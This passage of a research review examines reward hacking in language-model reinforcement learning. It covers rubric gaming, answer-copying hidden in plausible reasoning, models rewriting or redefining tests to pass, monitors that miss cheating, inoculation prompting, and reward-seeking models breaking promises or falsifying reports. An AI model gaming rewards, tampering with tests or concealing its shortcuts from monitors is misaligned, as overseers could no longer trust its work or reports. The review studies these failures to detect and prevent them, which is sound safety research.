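The size of the damage depends on the grader and the answers being graded. GPT-4o-mini graded answers to separate science test questions and was also instructed to ignore unsupported claims. Its scores for the baseline and the alternative were much closer, at 0.682 and 0.735 for the 3B model and 0.815 and 0.829 for the 7B model.

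*OPD Before RL* did not test a policy with the criteria in its own prompt. Such a policy could copy their exact wording, so the risk is plausibly higher. RuscaRL's prompt instructs the model not to reveal that it has seen the criteria, but the teacher in *OPD Before RL* had a similar instruction.

### Rubrics that leave out part of what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated this problem from mistakes by the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on plain prompts, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had a panel of three leading commercial models check the results.

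The judge's mistakes were measured among the criteria that it had only just begun to mark as met. With the weak judge in medicine, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

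The strong judge did not solve the problem of missing criteria. When the panel used the rubric to compare medical answers, it preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 2.91 in conciseness, 1.10 in relevance and 0.85 in factual correctness.

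Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content. A longer answer with more claims can therefore score higher even if more of the claims are false. A developer who puts such a rubric in the prompt gives the policy the same one-sided criteria.

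*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the usual practice of adding up weighted criteria, because an answer that misses the most important advice can make up the points with easy extras. When an untrained model's medical answers were edited to test this, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then trained Qwen3-4B and scored how appropriate its answers were, using physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, and training with the ordinary sum lowered this to 26.0. When the judge gave credit only for whole groups of criteria, with the wording unchanged, the score was 34.9. It was 34.2 when they kept the ordinary sum but added one criterion asking for an answer that stays in scope and suits the person asking. Both explanations therefore seem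 partly right, but neither change brought the score close to the untrained model's.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models and graded the answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. For the 8B model in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, so no single shortcut is rewarded every time. The same criteria remain for every rollout in a group, which keeps their rewards comparable.

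Removing about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8B model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all criteria were kept. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given higher scores, 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, but finding the peak requires regular grading by a judge that costs about 20 times as much.

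Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears in only 12.5% of steps. Removing the three together raises this to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that grouped removal further improved the stronger judge's score. They changed only the reward, so their results don't show what would happen if the full rubric were also in the prompt. A policy with every criterion in its prompt might target all of them at every step, regardless of which ones were scored.

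### Whether knowing the whole reward discourages gaming

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed MeRF, argue that describing the reward in the prompt should make one kind of gaming less likely. If no rollout solves the puzzle, a policy trained without the scoring rules in its prompt may learn to collect only the format points, because it has no information that a correct answer is worth more. They give an example from early in ordinary training, in which the response considers one of the puzzle's statements and then declares all five people to be knights. They suspect the model wrote it for the format reward.

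The argument makes sense when the easy behavior gets less reward than a real solution, as it does under MeRF's rules. But exploiting a serious loophole may get as much reward as a correct answer. Describing the whole reward in the prompt then does nothing to discourage the policy from exploiting the loophole, and could help the policy find it.

Zhang and colleagues did not test that case, because they used a sound reward even when they described it falsely. The higher entropy of MeRF-trained models is compatible with their argument, but entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are rather than whether the model is honest.

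No published experiment seems to have trained the same policy on the same flawed reward with and without an accurate description of that reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest, training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics both with ordinary rubric scoring and with RuscaRL. In the table, rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's usual criteria.

| Training | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
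|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Rubric scores only | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| RuscaRL | 32.1 | 26.7 | 11,900 |

Showing the criteria neither prevented the gaming nor made it worse. The difference between 26.0 and 26.7 is much smaller than the variation among the three runs of each method. But this is weak evidence about descriptions in general, because RuscaRL withdraws the criteria early, the two methods used different batch settings, and a list of criteria doesn't show what is missing from it.

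Researchers could use the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues to test the effect of added text directly. They could train one model with the lenient verifier alone and another with the same verifier plus a prompt sentence describing what it checks. They could then give both models prompts without that sentence and count how often each lists trains by name instead of stating a rule.

### Hints that give away the answer

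If a hint gives away the answer, the policy can earn the reward by copying the answer. The update also reinforces the reasoning written before the copied answer, even if that reasoning does not lead to it. If the developer removes the hint from the prompt when computing the update, the update also trains the model to state answers that nothing in its prompt or reasoning supports.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, put the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these prompts. The model learned to copy the number and failed when they removed or replaced it.

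The model's written reasoning often hid the copying. One problem was to count the ways to arrange seven books under certain conditions, and the answer is 48. The model wrote a product that equals 96, gave the result as 48 and earned the reward. A reader who didn't check the multiplication would see an ordinary solution.

Their detection method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often it earns the reward. A model that has copied the answer can give it almost at once, whereas one that is working it out usually needs most of its reasoning. With made-up numbers, the results could be:

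| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when solving | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Success when copying | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The TRACE score is the area under this curve, which is 0.25 for solving and about 0.93 for copying. A response counts as gaming if its score is above the model's average before training.

On the mathematics problems, TRACE had an F1 score close to the maximum of 1 (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms). A larger language model that monitored the reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7. In a programming version, the prompt contained a full solution and told the model not to cheat, and to admit it if it used the solution. TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1, so the instruction to admit copying did little to make it visible.

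These answers were planted as loopholes, not as teaching hints. A teaching hint rarely states the answer outright, but it can come close, as HiLL's hint about the trapezoid's diagonal did. TRACE would also have to be used carefully with teaching hints, because a model that has read half of a solution may be able to answer early without doing anything wrong.

### Training rewards that overstate progress

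When some rollouts receive help, the average reward in the training log mixes two success rates. If a share s of rollouts have a hint, the policy succeeds with probability p without one and q with one, and a correct answer earns 1, then

logged reward = (1 − s) × p + s × q

Suppose half of the rollouts have hints, and the policy solves a fraction p of problems without hints and q with them. If p stays at 0.2 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the logged reward rises from 0.35 to 0.55, even though the policy is no better at solving problems without hints. The logged reward can also fall while unaided ability improves. If p instead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the developer withdraws all the hints, the logged reward falls from 0.35 to 0.30.

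Scores in the training log can rise because the policy is using the hints as the developer intended or because it is copying answers, and the log would look the same in both cases. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) examines reasoning tasks with loopholes, such as clues in the prompt or a set of possible answers small enough to make guessing worthwhile. On these tasks, training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated.

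Developers can avoid much of this confusion by logging p and q separately. Methods such as SAGE and Guide-GRPO already sample plain rollouts before giving any help, so they can measure p without extra rollouts.

### Checks that can expose these problems

Tests with plain prompts on new problems catch copied answers and inflated training rewards because the added text is gone. They don't catch answers that exploit a flaw in the verifier if the same verifier grades the test, since the exploit still works. The test needs a stricter verifier, like EleutherAI's secure one. Someone should also read a sample of the answers on which the two verifiers disagree, because some will be ordinary mistakes that the weaker verifier missed rather than gaming.

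With rubric rewards, a developer can keep some criteria out of training to check for gaming, but the held-out criteria have to measure something different from the rest. The models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had trained on another collection of rubrics, so HealthBench's usual criteria were new to them, yet their scores on those criteria still rose. Only the physicians' criteria, which measure whether the response gets the important decision right, showed the decline. Randomly setting aside a few criteria from the same checklist would probably have missed it.

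A second judge can catch the training judge's mistakes, and comparing answers without the rubric can reveal what the rubric leaves out. The second judge can be the same model with new instructions, which produced most of the drop from 0.830 to 0.404 in *OPD Before RL*. But judges can also disagree about overall quality, and a person then has to review the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers without a rubric. Among the pairs on which each judge reached a stable decision, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in nearly all, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90%.

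Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They sample responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much each response's log probability per token changes when the rubric is removed. This gap is HiLL's per-token hint reliance with the sign reversed, applied to a rubric. A gap near zero means that the model writes much the same way with or without the rubric. In all four main training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, even in the runs where the panel's score peaked much earlier. However, those policies trained only on plain prompts. In a policy trained with criteria in its prompt, the gap could change for reasons unrelated to quality.

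Developers should screen hints before using them. Searching the text for the final answer is easy but misses equivalent forms and near-answers like the trapezoid hint. A stricter screen, borrowed from TRACE, is to have the model answer immediately after reading the problem and the hint, and reject hints that often let it succeed without reasoning. During training, the developer can replace the answer in a suspect hint with a wrong one. If the model then gives that wrong answer, it was copying the hint. Wang, Joshi and colleagues consider this a stricter test than removing the hint.

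Biddulph and Carroll's method could also help before reinforcement learning begins. A developer could run the prompt optimizer against the planned reward and read the instructions it produces. If they describe a shortcut, the developer can repair the verifier before writing its rules into the training prompt.

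## Training prompts that forbid or permit gaming

Adding a line to the training prompt that forbids gaming doesn't change the verifier, so a rollout that exploits a loophole still gets full reward. Suppose seven of eight rollouts follow the prohibition and fail a hard problem, while the eighth overwrites the tests and passes. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, and the update makes the policy more likely to violate the same prohibition in later prompts.

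A prohibition has to make gaming so rare that the verifier almost never rewards it, because each gamed rollout that succeeds in a group of failures pushes the gaming rate up. A run of 600 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, produces about 154,000 rollouts. If the prohibition cuts the gaming rate to one in 1,000, the policy will game about 150 times. In their programming prompt, Wang, Joshi and colleagues told the model not to cheat, but it still copied the planted solution.

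### What happened when the prompt forbade gaming

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested two prohibitions in an environment where gaming is easy to measure. The model must use arithmetic to combine a few numbers into a target, using each number once. It receives two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and one with the test. It returns edited versions of both, so it can change the test as well as fill in the answer. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the answer with the original problem. A response that passes the test but fails this check counts as gaming.

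In one problem, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. One trained model found no solution and rewrote the test so that it would always pass. Another found an expression that equals 175 and changed the target to 175.

Only two of eight open models learned to game the test through reinforcement learning without earlier training on the task. Several others learned to do so when they were first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% gamed the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the most susceptible, and after both stages it gamed the test on 96% of problems.

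Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning on this model with various remedies, including two prohibitions in the prompt. The milder one forbade modifying the test file and allowed only legitimate arithmetic. The stricter one banned tricks of any kind and warned that any attempt would invalidate the solution. The warning was false, because the verifier still accepted altered tests.

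Both prohibitions kept gaming below 20%, so the policy did not simply learn to ignore them. But the share of problems it really solved fell to zero with the stricter prohibition and settled near 40% with the milder one. The cause of this collapse is unclear, but the policy may have learned to collect only the format reward, which did not require solving the problem, as some small models did in experiments by Taveekitworachai and colleagues.

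Changing the reward or the data worked better than changing the prompt. Subtracting 0.25 to 0.75 points from the reward of each gamed response also kept gaming below 20%, and the policy continued to improve at the real task. Removing the gamed solutions before the imitation stage kept gaming near zero and gave the best performance on the real task, about 78%. Both remedies require detecting gaming, which is easy here because a program can compare the returned files with the originals, but is often difficult in practice.

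### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting instead uses a training prompt that asks for or permits the unwanted behavior, so that the model ties the behavior to that prompt and shows it less under the plain prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this only in supervised fine-tuning.

In their main coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained the base model Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that hard-code the one test case shown in the prompt and fail on other inputs. The inoculation prompts asked for this kind of solution. Tested without them, the model hard-coded less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with plain prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more problems than before training, although every training example hard-coded the test case. The researchers think it still learned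 correct Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, gave much less protection.

This may work because the model learns less from an example when the prompt already makes the behavior likely. In a single update, the push on a training token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, as it is for a rewarded token in reinforcement learning. If the first token of a hard-coded answer has probability 0.05 under the plain prompt and 0.8 under a prompt that asks for hard-coding, the push is proportional to 0.95 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

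Consistent with this, the prompts that most strongly elicited a behavior before training tended to be the best at suppressing it afterward. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined. The fifth was the Qwen experiment above, in which none of the prompts made the untrained model hard-code anything. Inoculation still worked there, so prior elicitation can't be the whole explanation.

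Inoculation can also be selective. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the method at about the same time, fine-tuned a model on responses written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once they removed the instruction.

Small changes in wording can make a large difference. Wichers and colleagues tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, by training a model on conversations in which the user's arithmetic was always right. Instructing the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than instructing it to "respond" as if the solution was correct. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake in a rebuilt version of this test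 that blocks shortcuts.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the training responses stay the same when the prompt changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses itself, so instructing it to game produces more gaming for the verifier to reward. An inoculation prompt may make gaming depend more on its presence, but it also gives the policy more practice at gaming. Which effect is stronger can vary between experiments, and published results disagree.

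The most favorable result comes from Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues used an inoculation prompt to tell the models that they could override the test and how to do it. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gamed nearly every problem during training. When the researchers removed the inoculation text, gaming almost disappeared. They conclude that the behavior depends on the prompt and is not deeply ingrained.

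A less favorable explanation is advantage collapse, which also occurs when all eight rollouts game the test. Both models gamed very rarely at the start of reinforcement learning, so a prompt that quickly makes every rollout game could stop most of the training and leave the policy close to where it began. This can't fully explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because its real performance fell early in training and then partly recovered. But it ended up solving fewer problems than it did with the reward penalties, as one would expect if the policy had gamed the test for much of its training.

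Results were less encouraging in a December 2025 experiment that trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on LeetCode programming problems. The verifier called a function named run_tests(), and the model could define its own version, which replaced the real one. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. The model discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and without any intervention the trained models gamed about 79% of new problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the function anyway.

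The experiment repeated each condition with three random seeds. Some models trained with inoculation prompts rarely gamed under the plain prompt, while others gamed almost every time. The prompt that protected best against gaming described the loophole, but it also reduced the number of correct solutions the most. A penalty based on a perfect detector kept gaming near zero, and models trained with it solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

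Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. The Countdown-Code models had seen examples of gaming before reinforcement learning, and their prompt described the exact exploit. Qwen3-4B had to discover the loophole during training, unless its prompt described it. Chance may also have played a part, since Countdown-Code reports one inoculation result for each of two models, and outcomes in the LeetCode runs varied substantially with the seed.

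It is also unclear how specific an inoculation prompt should be. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's on-policy reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for fine-tuning. To write a specific prompt, the developer must know in advance how the model will game the reward.

### Protection against wider misbehavior

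Inoculation may prevent gaming from spreading to other kinds of misbehavior even if it doesn't prevent gaming itself. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny tested this with the programming problems and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct model described earlier. After training the model, they put it in situations where it could deceive users, blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

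Models that learned to game without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned on these tests. Models trained with a prompt that called reward hacking acceptable in this case also learned to game, but their misalignment scores were about as low as those of models that never learned to game. Each of these conditions had five runs.

The synthetic documents also presented gaming as acceptable, but this message protected models only when it was in the training prompt. Models trained on the documents before learning to game scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to game without them. Yet when questioned, the models trained on the documents approved of gaming and defended that view in debate, so asking a model what it thinks of gaming was a poor guide to how later training would affect it.

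Jose and Stastny also report that a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested. The effect on emergent misalignment therefore seems to depend on the model or environment, like the effect on gaming.

### Recontextualization

An inoculation prompt makes the policy game more while it is sampling responses. Recontextualization avoids this by using different prompts for sampling and for the update:

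1. The trainer adds an instruction that discourages the unwanted behavior, such as a request to be honest.
2. The policy writes its responses to this prompt, and the usual reward scores them.
3. The trainer replaces the instruction with one that permits or encourages the behavior.
4. The optimizer computes the update as if the policy had written the responses to the permissive prompt.

A response that games the reward may still earn a high score, but the policy then learns to game when the prompt permits it, not when the prompt forbids it. An honest response that earns a high score teaches the policy to respond honestly even when the prompt permits gaming. The next table compares this approach with the simpler ones.

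| Method | Sampling prompt | Gaming in the rollouts | What a rewarded gamed response teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | forbids gaming | less | to game despite a prohibition |
| Inoculation | permits gaming | more | to game with permission |
| Recontextualization | forbids gaming | less | to game with permission |

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports less gaming in four settings. Models trained with recontextualization were less likely to satisfy the grading criteria at the expense of a good answer, write special-case code to pass incorrect tests, overwrite the function that evaluates their code, or flatter users.

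The experiments in the chat and incorrect-test settings used a simpler procedure than GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini wrote many responses to each prompt and was then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones. In the chat setting, giving the model general permission to overfit the criteria worked better than asking for the particular trick, so developers may not need to predict exactly how a model will game the reward.

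An early experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward that favored lies if they got past a detector that caught 70% of them. Sampling with an instruction to be honest, then updating with a neutral prompt or one that told the model to lie, gave a higher true reward than ordinary training. It also did better than keeping the honesty instruction throughout, which is further evidence that a prohibition alone may not be enough.

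However, the benefit may have come from weaker updates rather than from what the prompts said. Because the sampling and update prompts differed, the ratio of new to old probabilities often fell outside GRPO's clipping range, and many responses contributed nothing to the update. This limited how much the policy changed. When the researchers produced similarly skewed ratios in ordinary training, or used random prompts for recontextualization, the results were about as good. They have since recommended a different way of computing the ratio.

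Recontextualization can also make training less effective when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced lying by itself. Training with recontextualization reached a somewhat lower reward and reduced lying less. A developer who doesn't know how flawed the reward is would have to accept the risk of these worse results to guard against a flawed reward.

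The method can also make models slightly worse at following instructions. In the sycophancy experiment, the recontextualized model scored about 2% lower than the ordinary one on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. This is probably because many training responses don't follow the update prompt. If every update prompt tells the model to lie but only a quarter of the responses contain a lie, the other three quarters train the model to ignore the instruction.

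Reversing the two prompts, so that the sampling prompt encouraged misbehavior and the update prompt did not, taught models to game the reward even though the labels were correct. Methods that include a hint during sampling and drop it from the update have the same structure, so if a hint leads the policy to a loophole, training could teach the policy to exploit it without the hint.

### Labeling how strict the grading is

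A developer may know roughly how a reward is flawed but be unable to fix it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose describing the flaw in the prompt. Each training prompt has a label for how reliable or biased the grading of that example is. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model trained with. Like MeRF's scoring rules, the label accurately specifies the reward, but it varies between examples and stays in the prompt after training. They tested the idea in two deliberately small experiments.

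The reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user gives an answer to an addition problem, such as 8 for 3 + 4, and the model has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on a number s, which sets how easily the evaluator is fooled:

| User's answer | Model says it is correct | Model says it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

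During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. At test time, the level was 0%, which the model had never seen.

Harris and colleagues trained one baseline without labels and another with randomly shuffled labels. Both falsely agreed with the user in about 48% of all answers, and their accuracy was close to 50%. About half of the users' answers were wrong, so the baselines must have agreed with nearly all of the wrong ones. With correct labels, false agreement fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose to 73.8%. The improvement was unreliable, because only six of the nine runs learned to use the label and the other three stayed sycophantic.

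The labeled model had an easier task than "training on flawed feedback" suggests. When the user's answer is wrong, agreeing earns s and disagreeing earns 1. Because s averages 1 over the training range, a policy that can't see the label earns the same on average either way and has no reason to correct the user. A policy that sees the label can learn that correcting the user earns more whenever the level is below 67%, as it is in half of the training examples. At 0%, it only has to extend a pattern it has already learned. The experiment doesn't show that a label can produce honest behavior when every evaluator in training rewards agreement.

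The second experiment is closer to that case but used supervised fine-tuning. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted answers, each labeled with its slant, and then tested it with a label that described an unbiased evaluator. The model treated opposing sides of an issue evenly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model, given the same request for balance, reached 82.0%, so the labels prevented only some of the damage from the slanted data. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, so the scores may be somewhat biased.

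### How the behavior can come back

Inoculation ties the unwanted behavior to a prompt, so the same prompt, or a similar one, may bring the behavior back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that even harmless text can do this. Its experiments used supervised fine-tuning and measured broad misalignment, not reward gaming.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model seemed well behaved on ordinary questions. When the prompt called it a truth-seeking AI, some of its answers became misaligned, although the same prompt had no such effect before training. In another experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, could also bring back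 the unwanted character.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, which may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. After training on another model's answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was repeated. After training on its own answers, it did so 11.6% of the time, and prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. But training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B, so developers can't rely on this protection.

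Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured gaming directly, also after supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on hard-coded solutions to Python exercises, using an inoculation method that mixes in clean examples. The trained model hard-coded solutions to 4.9% of new problems when given ordinary prompts. When the prompt contained the inoculation text or a close variant, the rate was 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the original model given that text.

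This could matter in everyday use, because programmers often ask a model to make the tests pass, and some inoculation prompts contain similar wording. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English text with a new token that users can't type. They first teach the token's meaning to the frozen model, then use it as the inoculation prompt, and finally remove the token before release. On the Python exercises, this lowered Qwen's hard-coding rate when prompted with the English text from 75.6% to 29.7%, about the level of the original model. On Gemma, the rate fell only from 80.1% to 73.7%. They found that the behavior remains in the model, hidden behind an input users can't reach.

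### How much any fixed prompt would do

Some of the protection may not depend on the inoculation prompt's content. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model may tie whatever it learns to that sentence and show less of it when the sentence is gone. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested this in seven fine-tuning setups by comparing inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise.

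In most of the setups, at least one irrelevant prompt weakened some of the learned behaviors, occasionally as much as an inoculation prompt did. Inoculation prompts also often suppressed behavior that the developer wanted to keep, and hints could do the same.

Riché and Warncke then replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rewordings, so that the model had no fixed sentence to associate with the behavior. This restored much of the wanted behavior but usually brought back some of the unwanted behavior. On a dataset of reward-hacking examples, rewording removed most of the protection against broader misalignment. They conclude that the fixed wording explains part of inoculation's effect, though they can't say how much, and that the prompt's meaning also matters. Each training run used a single seed.

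*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that the meaning of the prompt matters. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Prompts that asked for the unwanted trait protected better than placebo prompts. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the flawed deception experiment, where random prompts did about as well as meaningful ones. A clearer test would repeat the LeetCode runs with an irrelevant sentence in place of the inoculation prompt, using enough seeds to separate the effect of the wording from the large differences between runs.

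## Whether knowing the reward teaches a model to seek it

A policy that trains with the scoring rules in its prompt could learn to do the task well, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, which in RLVR is the verifier. Suppose the prompt asks for a 100-word summary of a report and says that an accurate summary of that length earns one point. A policy trying to write a useful summary and one trying to earn the point will write much the same text and receive the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for favoring either.

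A policy that aims at points behaves differently from one that aims at a useful summary when the rules no longer match what the designers intended. If the rules award a point for every fact, the policy that aims at points will include trivial facts, while the other will leave them out and score lower.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that such behavior occurs but not how often.

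Reward-seeking differs from specification gaming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, can behave well as long as it believes good behavior earns reward.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

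The simplest test would be to state a grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. Højmark and colleagues decided against this because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. A reward-seeking model that reasoned this way would look loyal to users.

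Reading the model's reasoning also misses some reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that present an invented fact as true. Each set had about 4,600 documents. Some described a grader that prefers Python code that builds a list in one line (a list comprehension) to code that adds one item at a time (a for-loop). The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, because the trained model could then have imitated it. The test prompts didn't mention the preferences, so the model had to recall them from training.

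If the model were taught only what the grader likes, the result would be ambiguous. A model that starts writing comprehensions may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. This kind of inference occurred in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and started writing them.

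To rule out this inference, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the rates are 70% and 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both parties has a gap near zero. A general increase in one style cancels out of the gap because both copies read about both styles.

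For averages over several tests, they used the difference in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate. This keeps an effect visible even when the model already uses a style nearly all the time. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 95% to about 96.6%.

They checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. Three versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had learned to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, possibly because the original model already did before this training. The safety research group Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned through RLVR to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, this training had raised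 the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment compared four checkpoints, from early to late, of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. For each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

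On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on tasks with an ethical dilemma and on longer programming exercises.

The increase might have occurred because later checkpoints remembered the documents better. The other gaps changed little, which is some evidence against this, though better memory would not widen a gap between two parties the model cared about equally. Højmark and colleagues examined memory, longer reasoning and several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the increase.

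They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the work only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

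The gap in promise-breaking between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it less honest. The large change came when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

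This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect. Both results can be right, because the models and their training differed. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. They had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking could reflect a poor setup.

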